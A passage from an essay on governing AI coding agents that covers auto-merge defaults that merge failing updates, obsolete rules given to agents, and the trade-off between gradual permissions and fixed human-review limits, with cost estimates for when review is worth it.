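Teams can also give agents or scripts more freedom by accepting a default setting. *AI Agent Governance* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a recipe in GitHub's documentation for automatically merging updates to the outside packages a project uses. GitHub advises teams using the recipe to require certain checks to pass. No check is required by default, and without this requirement the recipe merges updates that have failed their checks. When Mikhalev tried this in a test project in October, GitHub merged a failing change two seconds after the command ran. With one check marked as required, the same command waited.

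Mikhalev uses agents to maintain more than a hundred public projects alone. In 30 days, these projects received 3,380 sets of changes to their main code. One person reading them for eight hours a day, every day, would have had about four minutes for each. A maintainer that busy is unlikely to discover a dangerous default by reading every set of changes.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

Teams can also trust agents too little, usually because they keep a rule after the reason for it has gone. Fung says obsolete processes rarely disappear on their own, and gives the example of a large weekly meeting on a previous team, where people worked on their laptops except when it was their turn to report. When Fung asked why they still held the meeting, everyone realised it was unnecessary, and they cancelled it.

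Instructions to agents can become obsolete in the same way. Daily News' *Insights from Anthropic's Claude Code Team on AI Coding Agents and Workflows*, a summary of the team's conversation with Willison, reports that Claude Code's standing instructions have shrunk by 80%. Examples and prohibitions make newer models such as Claude Fable 5 perform worse. A rule such as "never edit more than three files", written for a model in 2025, may cause today's model to leave a feature half finished.

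A rule that is too strict is easy to overlook because it never causes an incident and costs only a little each day. With the shop's numbers, each unnecessary review of a bug fix wastes $15. More importantly, the money spent on 67 of those reviews would pay for about one review of a system design, which would prevent $5,000 of loss.

Rules also accumulate because people add them after incidents and nothing prompts anyone to remove them. Fung's team explicitly allows its members to question and end old processes. It would also help to write down why each rule exists and which model it was written for, so that the team can test it when the model changes. The team can remove a rule if it was written for a fault that the new model no longer has, but a better model is not enough to justify removing a rule that exists because a mistake would wipe the customer database.

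### Gradual permission or fixed limits

The Claude Code team gradually widens agents' permissions based on its automated reviewer's results. The main argument for this approach is that people's attention is scarce. Fung wants people to review the work that needs their expertise. That work changes with each model, so a fixed list of what to review would soon have them checking the wrong things.

Other developers keep certain decisions for people, no matter how good the agents' record is. Hutchison (2026), in *The Agent That Never Merges*, describes this policy at Vycari, a company with two founders. Overnight, an agent reads the list of open issues, decides which are ready, and implements the oldest of those. An automated reviewer comments on the result, and the agent works through the comments. In the morning, Hutchison decides whether to merge the pull request.

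Vycari also limits which tasks reach the agent. An issue belongs on the list only if a cheap model could fix it that night without asking a question. Planned features are labeled so that the agent skips them, and a person builds those with an agent from start to finish. Hutchison argues that an unsupervised agent can save a lot of time or create a lot of problems, depending on "what you refuse to let it decide on its own". Vycari has no staff for testing or operations, so the founders would have to repair any damage themselves.

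Mikhalev reserves some decisions for a different reason. Agents wrote most of the 3,072 sets of changes recorded under Mikhalev's name in those 30 days, and the record doesn't show which ones. Mikhalev concludes that control can't depend on who made a change, so it must depend on who may decide what. The gap in the record is also a serious problem for gradual permission, which needs a separate record for each model and kind of task. A team could fix this by giving agents their own accounts and noting the model for each change, but many teams don't do this yet.

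Fixed limits are practical because a new model doesn't change them. Vycari can switch models without restarting any count, and Grazier's server enforces a rule that only people can merge. But the rule doesn't ensure that the person reads the code. Hutchison's pull requests arrive with passing tests and a score of five out of five from the automated reviewer. After a few hundred of those, it would be easy to merge the next one without reading it.

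Whether a team should make human review a fixed rule or revise it as results come in depends mostly on how much a failure would cost. Suppose a change to the structure of the shop's order database could cause a loss of $1 million, reviewers would catch half of the serious faults, and a review costs $500. Review is worth its cost unless the chance of a serious fault is below 0.1%. To show that the chance is that low, the shop would need 3,000 changes without a serious fault, which would take 300 years at ten changes a year. The shop may as well make review of these changes a fixed rule, because it could never collect enough results to justify dropping it. For bug fixes, two weeks of results are enough to show whether review can be dropped, so a fixed rule would waste money once the agent had passed that test.

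The limit should therefore depend on what a change can damage, not on whether people call it a fix or a feature. A one-line bug fix to the payment code may need a person's approval more than a new page of gift ideas does.

A team can also give agents more freedom by making faults cheaper. Suppose the shop releases each new feature to 5% of its customers first and can switch it off within minutes, which cuts the loss per serious fault from $4,000 to $800. Reviewing a feature then prevents only $60 of loss, even with the original model, so the shop can skip the review. It doesn't need a long record to do this or have to start again with the next model. But switching off a faulty feature doesn't restore the order records it has overwritten, so a person should still review any feature that changes stored data.
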